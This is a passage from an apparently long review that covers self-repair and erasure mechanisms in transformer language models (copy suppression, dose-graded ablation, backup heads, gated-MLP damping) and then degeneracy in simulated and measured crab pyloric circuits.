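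The best-understood erasing component is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2-small, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in indirect object identification (IOI). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the head does on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war", earlier layers promote "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour reduces the model's average error on ordinary text, even though it works against the right answer in IOI.

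McDougall and colleagues checked each step against the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the strongest match for a predicted token was an earlier occurrence of that same token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. These tests used idealized inputs, so they also removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output. The remaining output reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

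Copy suppression produces anti-erasure because head 10.7 has no prediction to suppress once the name movers stop promoting a name. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and added up the changes in the later heads' contributions. Head 10.7 and its companion 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had not strongly opposed the correct name before the ablation. McDougall and colleagues conclude that these heads use a different mechanism.

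### Separating erasure from replacement

In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, an early component's output *x* equals a signal *u* in the intact model, and a later component adds *f* to it. Under erasure, *f* = −*x*. Under true self-repair, *f* is 0 when *x* equals *u*, and *u* otherwise. Ablation raises *f* by *u* in both cases, from −*u* to 0 under erasure and from 0 to *u* under self-repair, so the value of *f* before ablation can distinguish erasure from self-repair.

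A later component could also supply exactly what the early one leaves out, so that *f* = *u* − *x*. This gap-filling component has the same values as McGrath's self-repairing one when the early component is intact and when it is missing. They differ only when the early component is partly disabled:

| Later component's contribution | *x* = *u* (intact) | *x* = *u*/2 | *x* = 0 (ablated) |
|---|---|---|---|
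| Erasure, *f* = −*x* | −*u* | −*u*/2 | 0 |
| Switch, *f* = 0 or *u* | 0 | *u* | *u* |
| Gap-filling, *f* = *u* − *x* | 0 | *u*/2 | *u* |

When the early component's signal is at half strength, the switch has responded in full, while the other two components have moved halfway. Erasure and gap-filling have the same slope and differ only by the constant *u*. A complete description therefore needs both how a later component responds to the earlier one's signal and what it would contribute without that signal. Removing the early component entirely adds only one data point, which is not enough to distinguish a switch from a graded response.

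### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of an earlier component's signal instead of only removing it. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, the researchers kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured how far the logits for the right verdict exceeded those for the wrong one.

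In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of this margin. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

The researchers then turned any replacement value for a core neuron into a position on a scale. If the neuron's activation is *a* on the current statement and *a*′ on its partner, let *m* be the average of the two and Δ = *a*′ − *a*. A replacement value *v* then has the dose

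λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

At a dose of +1 the neuron has its normal activation. At 0 it is halfway between the two statements and carries no information about which is true, and at −1 it has the partner's activation, so its signal is fully reversed. For example, suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and the average over the dataset is 2:

| Value that replaces 3 | Dose | Corresponds to |
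|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | Intact model |
| 2 | 0 | Mean ablation |
| 1 | −1 | Full reversal |
| 0 | −2 | Zero ablation |

Zero ablation here pushes the signal past full reversal instead of just removing it. On the false partner, whose normal activation is 1, the same ablation moves the value to +2, doubling the signal.

Mean ablation is neutral in this example only because the dataset's average is halfway between the two activations. If the activations were 3.5 and 2.5, replacing the 3.5 with the same average of 2 would give a dose of −2. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation was roughly neutral on average, but that doses for individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1. When resample ablation draws from a balanced set of true and false statements, it is about equally likely to leave the signal near +1, if the new value comes from a statement of the same kind, or to reverse it, if the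 value comes from the opposite kind. Unequal doses could therefore account for some of the apparent noise in self-repair, but nobody has rescored the earlier studies on ordinary text to find out how much.

### The law and its fit

Ahmad and colleagues used single neurons, and comparable single directions within heads and MLP layers, as the later components. They chose ones whose weights promoted or suppressed words about truth or falsity, and fixed the list before changing any dose. To measure a component's contribution, *E*, at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement when the core there was set to the mirror-image dose. *E* is the resulting fall in the margin, which is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

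Within the range of natural activations, from +1 to −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

*E* = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and it may differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is how much the component's contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less without it.

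The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model, for example, has a fitted constant of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so it lowers the margin by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 at the neutral dose and by 0.63 at full reversal. An ablation study would record large increases in its contribution, even though the neuron opposes the right verdict throughout. Some components changed sign and began to support the verdict, but outside the Llama model most of them did so only past full reversal, at doses that no ordinary statement produces.

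Of the 81 later components that the cores could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Counterweights may not outnumber relays elsewhere, because the researchers had picked components with recognizable truth words in their output weights.

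Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied. The lines explained from 65% of the variance at the new doses in Mistral to 91% in Llama. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is nearly gone. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, since joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the fitted lines did. The responses levelled off past full reversal, where the lines no longer fit.

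The slopes also have a basis in the model's fixed weights. A neuron's input weights determine what it picks up from the residual stream, and its output weights determine what it adds. Later components whose input weights more closely matched a core neuron's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This measure ranks components by how strongly they respond but does not distinguish counterweights from relays, so it does not predict which components will compensate for a loss. It also correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model as with its slope.

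### Whether the opposition was already there

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. On their account, each counterweight responds to the core's signal in the same way before and after an ablation, but contributes more afterward because that signal is weaker. They offer this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely to exist.

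The graded response is well supported for the components Ahmad and colleagues tested, but "opposition" can be misleading because a component can have a negative slope without making a negative contribution. One Mistral counterweight has a constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.1 at the neutral dose, which is the gap-filling pattern. The response already existed before the loss, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but the intact model showed no opposition that the loss could release, and the component supplies something new afterward.

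The main study also covers only one task and scores the answer at a single token, so it does not show that the same law holds for a paragraph of generated text or a fact that the model must retrieve in several steps. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components might not respond appreciably in the intact model and become active only under ablation, like the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. The dose experiments do not rule this out.

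The amount that counterweights restore varies greatly across models. At full reversal, the most prominent one in Gemma restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, disabling the equivalent neuron lowered the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight still pushed against the correct verdict at this dose, so disabling it raised the margin.

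### Why the estimates for normalization differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the counterweights' response to normalization, far less than the 30% of Rushing and Nanda. The main reason is that the two studies intervened differently. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shortened the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a core neuron's activation with one that carried the opposite signal, and at extreme doses the replacement was larger than the original. If the activation changes by *d* and *w* is the neuron's output vector, the squared length of the stream *h* becomes

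|*h*|² + 2*d*(*h* · *w*) + *d*²|*w*|²

The middle term is negative because the new signal opposes the one already in the stream. The last term grows with the square of the change, so a large enough reversal lengthens the stream. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream got longer on true statements as the dose became more extreme, and normalization then weakened the components' effects instead of amplifying them.

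The two percentages are also shares of different quantities. The 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later component's contribution. If *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, which is 40% of the direct effect of a head that supplied 0.5. The same rescaling changes the contribution of a later component at −0.1 by only 0.002. Rescaling can therefore account for much of the recovery in the final logit while barely changing any one component's contribution.

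Ahmad and colleagues bounded the effect by measuring the stream's length in 50 pairs of statements for each of three models. The largest change was 4.5%, at an extreme dose in Qwen, and the largest at full reversal was 0.6%. Some components' contributions also went from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the effect Rushing and Nanda found is real for deletions, and they recommend holding the normalization fixed when repeating the dose experiments with a deletion.

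### Backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues tested the same law on IOI, the task where researchers first noticed self-repair. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2-small as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the intervention could affect them. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppressing head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The paper labels five of the others as backups, and their slopes were between −0.127 and −0.018.

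Two more backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded. The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response that neither a straight line nor a simple switch would explain. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was responding at the same time. Changing head 10.7 along with the core made the response of 11.10 nearly straight, and a line then explained 97% of the variance instead of 41%.

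These results suggest that several backup heads already respond to the name movers in the intact model. But exchanging the names is a different test from removing the name movers. At full reversal, the name movers promote the other name as strongly as they had promoted the correct one, and at the neutral dose they carry a mixture of the two. Because their output is never absent, the experiment may not reveal a head that responds when no name has been promoted.

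Rushing and Nanda found evidence for such a response. They replaced the backup heads' input with the residual stream that the name movers receive, which is equivalent to zero-ablating everything in between. The backup heads then began to move names. One explanation is that earlier layers leave a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers normally remove this signal or add one indicating that the name has been moved. They also found other heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. In one such head in GPT-2-medium, the reduction was proportional to the amount of output added.

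The iterative inference hypothesis is one possible explanation for self-repair. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the estimate's error. If the estimate still lacks the name the task calls for, any later head that can supply it may do so. The hypothesis fits some tasks better than others, since models also contain specialized circuits whose steps a later layer cannot easily repeat.

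*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports further evidence that backup heads and copy-suppressing heads respond to the loss of other heads through different mechanisms. Working with Pythia-410M, the researchers removed, one after another, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, while the backup heads' response grew. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads but removed their direct contribution from the input of selected later heads only. Copy-suppressing heads again contributed more to the answer, but the backup heads' contribution stayed the same or fell slightly.

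The direct signal from the retrieval heads seems to be enough to control the suppression, but not the backup response. Backup heads may depend on components in between, or on other changes that a full ablation causes. A straight-line response would fit either route, because the dose law describes how much a head's contribution changes, not how the signal reaches it.

### Opposition between neighbouring layers

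Cancellation between components is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds, using about 100,000 tokens of text and models from seven families. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was clearest in the first two thirds of each network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

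A cosine of −0.2 is much further from zero than chance would produce in the main model, where vectors have 4,096 dimensions and two independent random vectors almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Patrawala and colleagues also showed that the second layer responds directly to the first. They varied the strength of the first layer's output from zero to twice its normal value, and the opposition increased almost in proportion. When they removed the output from the next layer's input, some layers, especially early ones, instead wrote in the missing direction.

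Opposition between neighbouring layers in ordinary runs looks much like a combination of anti-erasure and self-repair, but Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2-small, so this opposition cannot fully explain self-repair.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. In support, they show that the second layer strongly cancels some directions in the first layer's output while reinforcing others. They did not directly test whether the cancelled directions represent features that do not fit the context.

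Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective cause. They removed the previous layer's output from the input of the next MLP and divided what the next layer writes in that direction into three parts:

*A* + *C* − *D*

*A* is the contribution of attention, *C* is what the MLP would write without the previous layer's output, and *D*, called damping, is how much less the MLP writes because that output is present. The layers oppose each other when *D* is greater than *A* + *C*.

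Most recent language models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies a signal from the stream by the output of a gate. The usual gate functions, SiLU and GELU, are slightly negative rather than zero when the gate is closed. Many neurons write in roughly the same direction as they read, so they strengthen that direction when the gate is open and subtract a little of it when the gate is closed. At any given token, 62% to 83% of the gates are closed. Together, these small subtractions accounted for most or all of the damping of the previous layer's output in all ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied.

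In every gated model, the MLP damped the previous layer's output from a different token as much as, or slightly more than, that layer's output from the current token. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan used the output from another token, they also found the mix of cancelled and reinforced directions that Patrawala and colleagues had interpreted as selective correction. The average opposition between layers is therefore poor evidence that a model is correcting mistakes, though the model may still reject some individual features.

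An intervention confirmed that the closed gates contribute to the negative cosine between neighbouring layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative side of its gate functions. The average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but stayed at −0.170 in a control model that received the same training with normal gates. Llama-3.2-1B responded in the same way. Both altered models still worked but predicted text less well, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not measure whether the models also recovered less well from ablations.

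Damping implies some compensation by definition, because if the next MLP writes less in a direction when an earlier layer has written in it, removing the earlier layer's output makes the MLP write more. In the gated models, the next MLP counteracts an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured this mainly in the first five eighths of the network, while the clearest self-repair of logits occurs later. It is still unknown how much of that repair comes from closed gates.

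Their decomposition also changes what can be concluded from GPT-2. Its MLPs damp the previous layer's output through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. The layers reinforce each other overall only because *A* + *C* is greater than *D*. Since an MLP's immediate response to a removal depends on *D* alone, GPT-2 can compensate in this way even though its neighbouring layers do not oppose each other overall. But this general damping does not explain why particular attention heads begin to copy the correct name when the name movers are removed.

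## Simulated and measured pyloric circuits with different parameters and the same rhythm

In the best-known study of degeneracy in the pyloric circuit, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set its conductances. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit and picked out the ones that produced a normal rhythm. Most of the conductances can vary enormously as long as the combination is right.

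### Twenty million model circuits

Each model circuit had three cells: one LP, one PY that represented the whole PY group, and a pacemaker that combined AB with the two PDs. Every cell had eight conductances, and seven inhibitory synapses connected the cells. The pacemaker had separate fast and slow synapses onto both LP and PY, to represent AB's glutamate and the PDs' acetylcholine.

That makes 31 conductances, and testing three values of each in every combination would have taken more than 600 trillion simulations. Prinz and colleagues instead took cells from an existing database of almost 1.7 million model neurons that differed only in their conductances.

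A model pacemaker cell had to burst on its own every 1 to 2 seconds, with bursts lasting 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, and respond to input much as the real pacemaker does. Nine models qualified, and the researchers kept five that differed as widely as possible. LP and PY models had to be silent or fire slowly on their own, and to burst on rebound after inhibition. The two types differed only in how soon they had to fire after a weak inhibitory input, which was within 250 milliseconds for an LP and after 300 to 500 milliseconds for a PY. The researchers chose five of the 31 LP candidates and six of the 57 PY candidates, again for variety. Among the five LPs, the potassium conductance that ends each spike varied fourfold, and two cells had no calcium-dependent potassium conductance.

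Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. A strength of 0 means the synapse is missing, while 100 nS is enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed for as long as the input lasts. These values give 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synapses. Combined with the 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 possible trios of cells, they make 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and classifying them all took several months.

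### How many circuits passed

Some circuits failed because a cell stayed silent or never stopped firing, others because the bursts were irregular or PY fired before LP. Prinz and colleagues applied two tests to the rest. The loose test required only that the pacemaker's burst end before LP's began, and that LP start before PY did and stop before PY did. The strict test used 15 measures of the rhythm, such as its period, the length of each burst and the point in the cycle at which each cell started to fire. On every measure, a circuit had to fall within two standard deviations of the average for recordings from 99 lobsters.

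| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Loose test ("pyloric-like") | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Strict test ("pyloric") | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 trios of cells passed the strict test with at least one set of synapses. Six of the seven synapses took every tested value, from 0 to 100 nS, among the circuits that passed. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of these circuits and never stronger than 30 nS. This synapse is also weak in the living circuit, which is some evidence that the model captures how the real circuit works. The successful circuits also tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one from the pacemaker to LP, as experimenters had found in animals. That arrangement helps LP recover from inhibition before PY does.

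Circuits that pass the strict test can still have periods anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and for each of them collected all the circuits that differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 measures. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Within each group, most synapses still varied over their full range, and every LP and PY model appeared. The choice of pacemaker was much more restricted, because the pacemaker's own period largely sets the period of the whole circuit.

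The 2.2% is a poor estimate of the share of all possible settings that work. The researchers had already selected cells that burst or rebounded at about the right time, and conductances chosen entirely at random would probably succeed much less often. The grid was also coarse, with roughly threefold steps between neighbouring synaptic strengths.

Later searches treat all 31 conductances as continuous and train a neural network on simulated circuits to estimate which settings could have produced a given recording. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) cites an early search of this kind that needed 18 million simulations. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes one that used 3 million and added three measures to the original 15. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025)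 points out that even for a single model neuron, infinitely many sets of conductances are compatible with one firing pattern. With continuous conductances, it therefore makes more sense to describe the shape of the region those sets form than to count circuits.

### How one conductance offsets another

In the simplest case the region is a straight line. Suppose that sodium current reverses direction at +30 millivolts and potassium current at −80, and that a neuron is at −50. If 3 nS of sodium channels are open, the inward current is 3 × 80 = 240 picoamperes. If 8 nS of potassium channels are open, the outward current is 8 × 30 = 240 picoamperes, so the two cancel and the voltage holds steady. A neuron with 6 nS of sodium and 16 nS of potassium also holds steady at −50 millivolts, as does any neuron with the same ratio, so an experimenter who watched only the voltage could not tell them apart.

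However, the match holds only at that voltage. If something pushes both neurons to −20 millivolts while the same channels stay open, the first has a net outward current of 330 picoamperes and the second has 660, so the current driving the second neuron back toward the earlier voltage is twice as large.

In an example from *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Zachary Fournier, Leandro Alonso and Eve Marder randomly changed all the conductances within the cells of a full circuit model. LP lost sodium conductance, gained potassium conductance and stopped spiking. PY also lost sodium conductance, but it lost even more potassium conductance and kept spiking.

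In a real neuron, the channels open and close as the voltage changes, so the currents have to balance throughout the cycle, not just at one voltage. The settings that work can then form a much more complicated shape than a line.

### When the average of working neurons does not work

Modellers often set each conductance to its average over many animals. This is safe if the working settings lie on a straight line, because their average then lies on the line too. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reports a case in which averaging fails.

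They built 2,000 model neurons by setting five conductances to random values and kept the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. The first three neurons in the table below are examples that differ only in the sodium conductance, which drives a spike, and the potassium conductance, which ends it.

| Model neuron | Sodium (mS/cm²) | Potassium (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
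| 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A neuron in this model can fire a second spike only if it has enough sodium conductance to start one and enough potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first. A one-spike neuron must therefore be low in at least one of the two. The one-spike neurons form an L on a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, with an arm along each axis. Their average falls between the arms, where neither conductance is low enough to prevent a second spike.

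Neurons 1 and 3 illustrate the problem. Their midpoint has a sodium conductance of 225 and a potassium conductance of 60. Golowasch and colleagues show a neuron with almost exactly these values that fires more than one spike per burst, although its other three conductances also differ. They drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% fired a single spike.

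Averaging sometimes works. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged the neurons that fired two spikes per burst, the resulting model also fired two, and the method worked for the groups with more spikes too. Averaging fails when the region of working settings is so curved that its average lies outside it. The average and spread of each conductance don't reveal this curve. Measuring sodium conductance in one batch of cells and potassium conductance in another would show only that both tend to be low. An experimenter must measure both in the same cell to discover that at least one of them has to be low.

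### How much real crabs vary

The simulations show that very different circuits could produce the pyloric rhythm, but they don't show whether living animals have such different circuits. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, disputes the 2004 study on this point and discusses whether databases of models are suited to such a question in general.

Measurements do show large differences between animals. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in one identified neuron of the stomatogastric ganglion in 22 crabs, and each varied three- to fourfold. Other researchers have counted copies of messenger RNA (mRNA), from which a cell makes its channel proteins. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports two- to sixfold ranges in channel expression and conductance for many cell types in the stomatogastric ganglion and in the cardiac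 ganglion, which drives the heart. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, found three- to ninefold ranges in channel mRNA in the large cells of the crab's cardiac ganglion.

Measurement error could produce some of this spread, but probably not most of it. A crab's two PD neurons have closely matching counts of messenger RNA for the channel that passes an inward current when the voltage drops, but these counts vary three- to fourfold between crabs. The counts are an imperfect guide to the currents themselves because, as *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents* notes, several different messenger RNAs contribute to each current.

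The rhythm varies much less. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from 346 crabs under normal conditions. Measures such as the period and the timing of the LP burst had a typical spread of about 10%. Every measure varied more between crabs than within a single crab, so each animal seems to have its own slightly different version of the rhythm.

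### Conductances that vary together

Relating differences in conductance to differences in rhythm requires measuring both in the same animals, as Goaillard et al. (2009) did for *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*. In 69 crabs, the average period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds. The phases, the points in the cycle at which each cell starts and stops firing, varied much less. When a crab's rhythm is slower, every part of the cycle lengthens in proportion.

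In 22 of the crabs, Goaillard et al. measured the inhibition that LP receives from the pacemaker. The currents from AB and from the PDs reverse at different voltages, so the researchers could estimate the two separately. AB's share averaged 97 nS and varied by 32.5% between crabs (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average). The PDs' share averaged 57 nS and varied by 40.5%. The total varied by only 18.9%, because crabs with a strong synapse from AB tended to have weak ones from the PDs.

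That steadiness arises partly because the sum of two independent quantities usually varies proportionally less than either of them. If the strengths of the two synapses had been independent, their sum would have varied by about 26%. It varied by 19% because one synapse tends to be weak where the other is strong, an effect that is real but smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

A second relationship looks more like one conductance offsetting another. Neuromodulators switch on an inward current in LP that makes the cell more excitable, and the size of this current varied almost sixfold across 15 crabs. LP fired later in the cycle in crabs with a larger current (a correlation of 0.75), even though the current by itself should make LP fire earlier. Crabs with a large current also tended to have strong inhibition from the PDs, which delays LP, and Goaillard et al. suggest that the extra current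 may make up for part of this delay.

If so, the offset is incomplete. The strength of the PD synapses had a correlation of 0.77 with LP's phase, so it could statistically account for about 59% of the variation in when LP fired. The differences between these circuits affect the rhythm, but the rhythm stays within limits that serve the animal well enough. This is a weaker kind of degeneracy than Prinz and colleagues describe in their simulations, where they call the rhythms "virtually indistinguishable".

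Messenger RNA counts also varied together. In the LP neurons of 11 crabs, the counts for two channels that affect rebound firing rose with the delay in seconds before LP fired, but not with the phase at which it fired. In PD neurons, the count for one of these channels, which carries a potassium current that delays the next burst, rose with the period of the rhythm.

Which channels vary together depends on the type of cell. According to *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila*, the counts for sodium channels and for a potassium channel called Shab are correlated in neurons of the ganglion's slower circuit, but independent in the other cells researchers examined. This suggests that the correlations don't just reflect each crab's size or health, which would probably produce similar correlations in every cell.

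Goaillard et al. describe two reasons why a conductance might vary widely between healthy animals. Its exact value may hardly matter, as when a synapse is already so strong that strengthening it further has no effect. Or its value may matter a great deal, but other conductances vary with it in a way that preserves the rhythm. Correlations support the second reason but do not prove it, since two conductances could also be correlated just because the cell switches on the genes for both channels together. Goaillard et al. also mention a population of model LP neurons that behaved like real ones even though their conductances were not strongly correlated. These experiments measured only a few quantities in each crab, whereas a model of the circuit needs dozens.

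### Circuits that differ only when something disturbs them

Two neurons whose currents balance at −50 millivolts can respond differently when something shifts their voltage to −20. The same can happen in whole circuits. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied this in a circuit simpler than the pyloric one, a pair of neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn. Such pairs underlie rhythms such as the leech's heartbeat. The neurons had seven types of voltage- or calcium-dependent channel, modelled on those of the crab's LP neuron.

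Onasch and Gjorgjieva generated 750 neurons with random conductances, which can form 281,625 pairs, and varied the strength of the two synapses in each pair. They counted a circuit as working if the two cells did not fire at the same time, each started its burst almost exactly half a cycle after the other, and the period was between 100 and 800 milliseconds. About half of the pairs could meet these conditions with suitable synapses. The researchers selected 7,690 of the working circuits to study in detail.

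They then raised or lowered one channel conductance at a time, in 15 steps in each direction, and recorded how far the timing moved from the original half cycle. They averaged these shifts over the steps to give each circuit a stability score for each disturbance. Circuits with nearly the same timing before the disturbance could have very different scores. Some barely changed when a given conductance fell, while others lost their rhythm.

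Onasch and Gjorgjieva also used a circuit's responses to infer something about its unknown parameters. Certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular disturbance, even when the other conductances were unknown. The responses to two separate disturbances also helped predict the response to both at once, though the combined effect was not the sum of the two.

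This supports Bernard's point that the result of a knockout depends on the individual as well as the part removed. Living pyloric circuits also differ in how they respond to stresses such as heat. The simulations suggest that hidden differences in conductance are enough to produce this variety, even when the wiring is the same.

### Changes to synapses and changes within cells

In the 2004 search, six of the seven synapses could take any tested value, which suggested that synaptic conductances may be loosely constrained. But the search varied the conductances inside the cells only by choosing among 16 ready-made neurons, so it did not compare the two kinds fairly. Fournier and colleagues compared them directly in 2025. They used an algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, and ran it until they had 100 pyloric circuits. Each circuit had 27 intrinsic conductances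 (those within its three cells) and 7 synaptic ones, and their values differed many-fold between circuits.

The researchers changed either all of a circuit's intrinsic conductances at once or all its synaptic ones. With a range of 50%, for example, they multiplied each conductance by its own random number between 0.5 and 1.5. With a range of 100%, a conductance could fall to almost nothing or double. They tried 1,000 random changes at every range and used a classifier, trained on 1,200 hand-labelled examples, to determine how often the rhythm survived. For a rhythm to count as pyloric, the three cells had to burst in the right order with at least two spikes per burst.

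The exact sensitivity differed from circuit to circuit, so the circuits also had hidden differences. But in all 100 models, changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes within the cells.

One reason could be that the researchers changed 27 conductances in the first case and only 7 in the second. Random changes to more parameters have more chances to do damage. Some evidence against this explanation comes from two circuits in which Fournier and colleagues varied two conductances at a time, from zero to twice their normal values. The rhythm persisted in 49% to 61% of the combinations when they varied sodium and potassium within one cell, and in 62% to 94% when they varied two synapses.

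This comparison is fairer in number, but it covers only two of the 100 circuits. It also uses the two largest intrinsic conductances, which might be unusually influential. A comparison of all possible pairs would be more conclusive.

Synapses can be expected to matter less in this circuit because they are all inhibitory. An inhibitory synapse can only pull a cell's voltage towards the point at which the synapse's own current reverses, so once the voltage is close to that point, strengthening the synapse has little further effect. Excitatory synapses can activate other channels that amplify their effect, and Fournier and colleagues accept that a circuit dominated by excitation might be more sensitive to synaptic change. The eLife assessment of their study also recommends testing the result in other kinds of network.

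### How similar is "the same rhythm"?

All these results depend on how strictly the researchers define the rhythm. The classifier that Fournier and colleagues used mainly checks the order of the bursts. In one of their examples, changing the synapses slowed the rhythm and shifted the timing of the cells but kept the pattern similar to the original. The 15 measures from 2004 might have ruled out some changes that the classifier accepted, which could have made the advantage of synapses over intrinsic conductances smaller or larger.

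A loose test of burst order can count several qualitatively different rhythms as the same one. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, Stolting and Beer (2026) calculated that if each of three cells bursts once per cycle, the starts and ends of their bursts can occur in 120 different orders. Ten of these meet a loose test similar to the one from 2004. They searched a simplified model of the circuit for settings that passed the test and found eight of the ten orders. When they also rewarded realistic timing, every circuit they found had the same order.

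In the 2004 database, stricter definitions of the normal rhythm reduced the number of circuits much more than their variety. The strict test cut the number left by the loose test by about nine-tenths, and requiring a match within 10% left only hundreds of circuits in each group. The strengths of most synapses still covered their full range, so the finding that conductances can vary widely does not depend on a lenient test.

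The circuits may still seem equivalent only because they were tested on the normal rhythm alone. In a living animal, neuromodulators make the pyloric circuit produce many different patterns. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring their circuits to respond properly to neuromodulators might rule out many of them. Like the two serine codons, circuits that match under one condition may differ under another.

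The same caution applies to synapses with a strength of zero. Some pyloric circuits in the database lacked one or more synapses, and Prinz and colleagues remark that these synapses might appear redundant, in the loose sense that a circuit can do without them. They point out that such synapses may serve functions that the model did not require. All the model cells fired regularly on their own, but some real neurons behave chaotically in isolation. A circuit that contains a chaotic neuron can produce a regular rhythm only if every cell receives input from at least one of the others.

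### From one working circuit to another

A circuit might also stop working if it lost a synapse that other working circuits lack, because the cells in those circuits may be suited to working without it. Prinz and colleagues propose that each animal has mechanisms that steer its circuit towards a target level of performance. This is an interpretation that fits their results, but their simulations include no such mechanism.

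The same is true of the experiments in which researchers disturbed simulated circuits. When one conductance changes, the voltages and currents elsewhere in the circuit may immediately shift in ways that help preserve the rhythm, much as later heads in a language model respond to an ablation. But the other conductances stay where the researchers set them, so if the rhythm survives, the new combination of conductances happens to be another that produces it.

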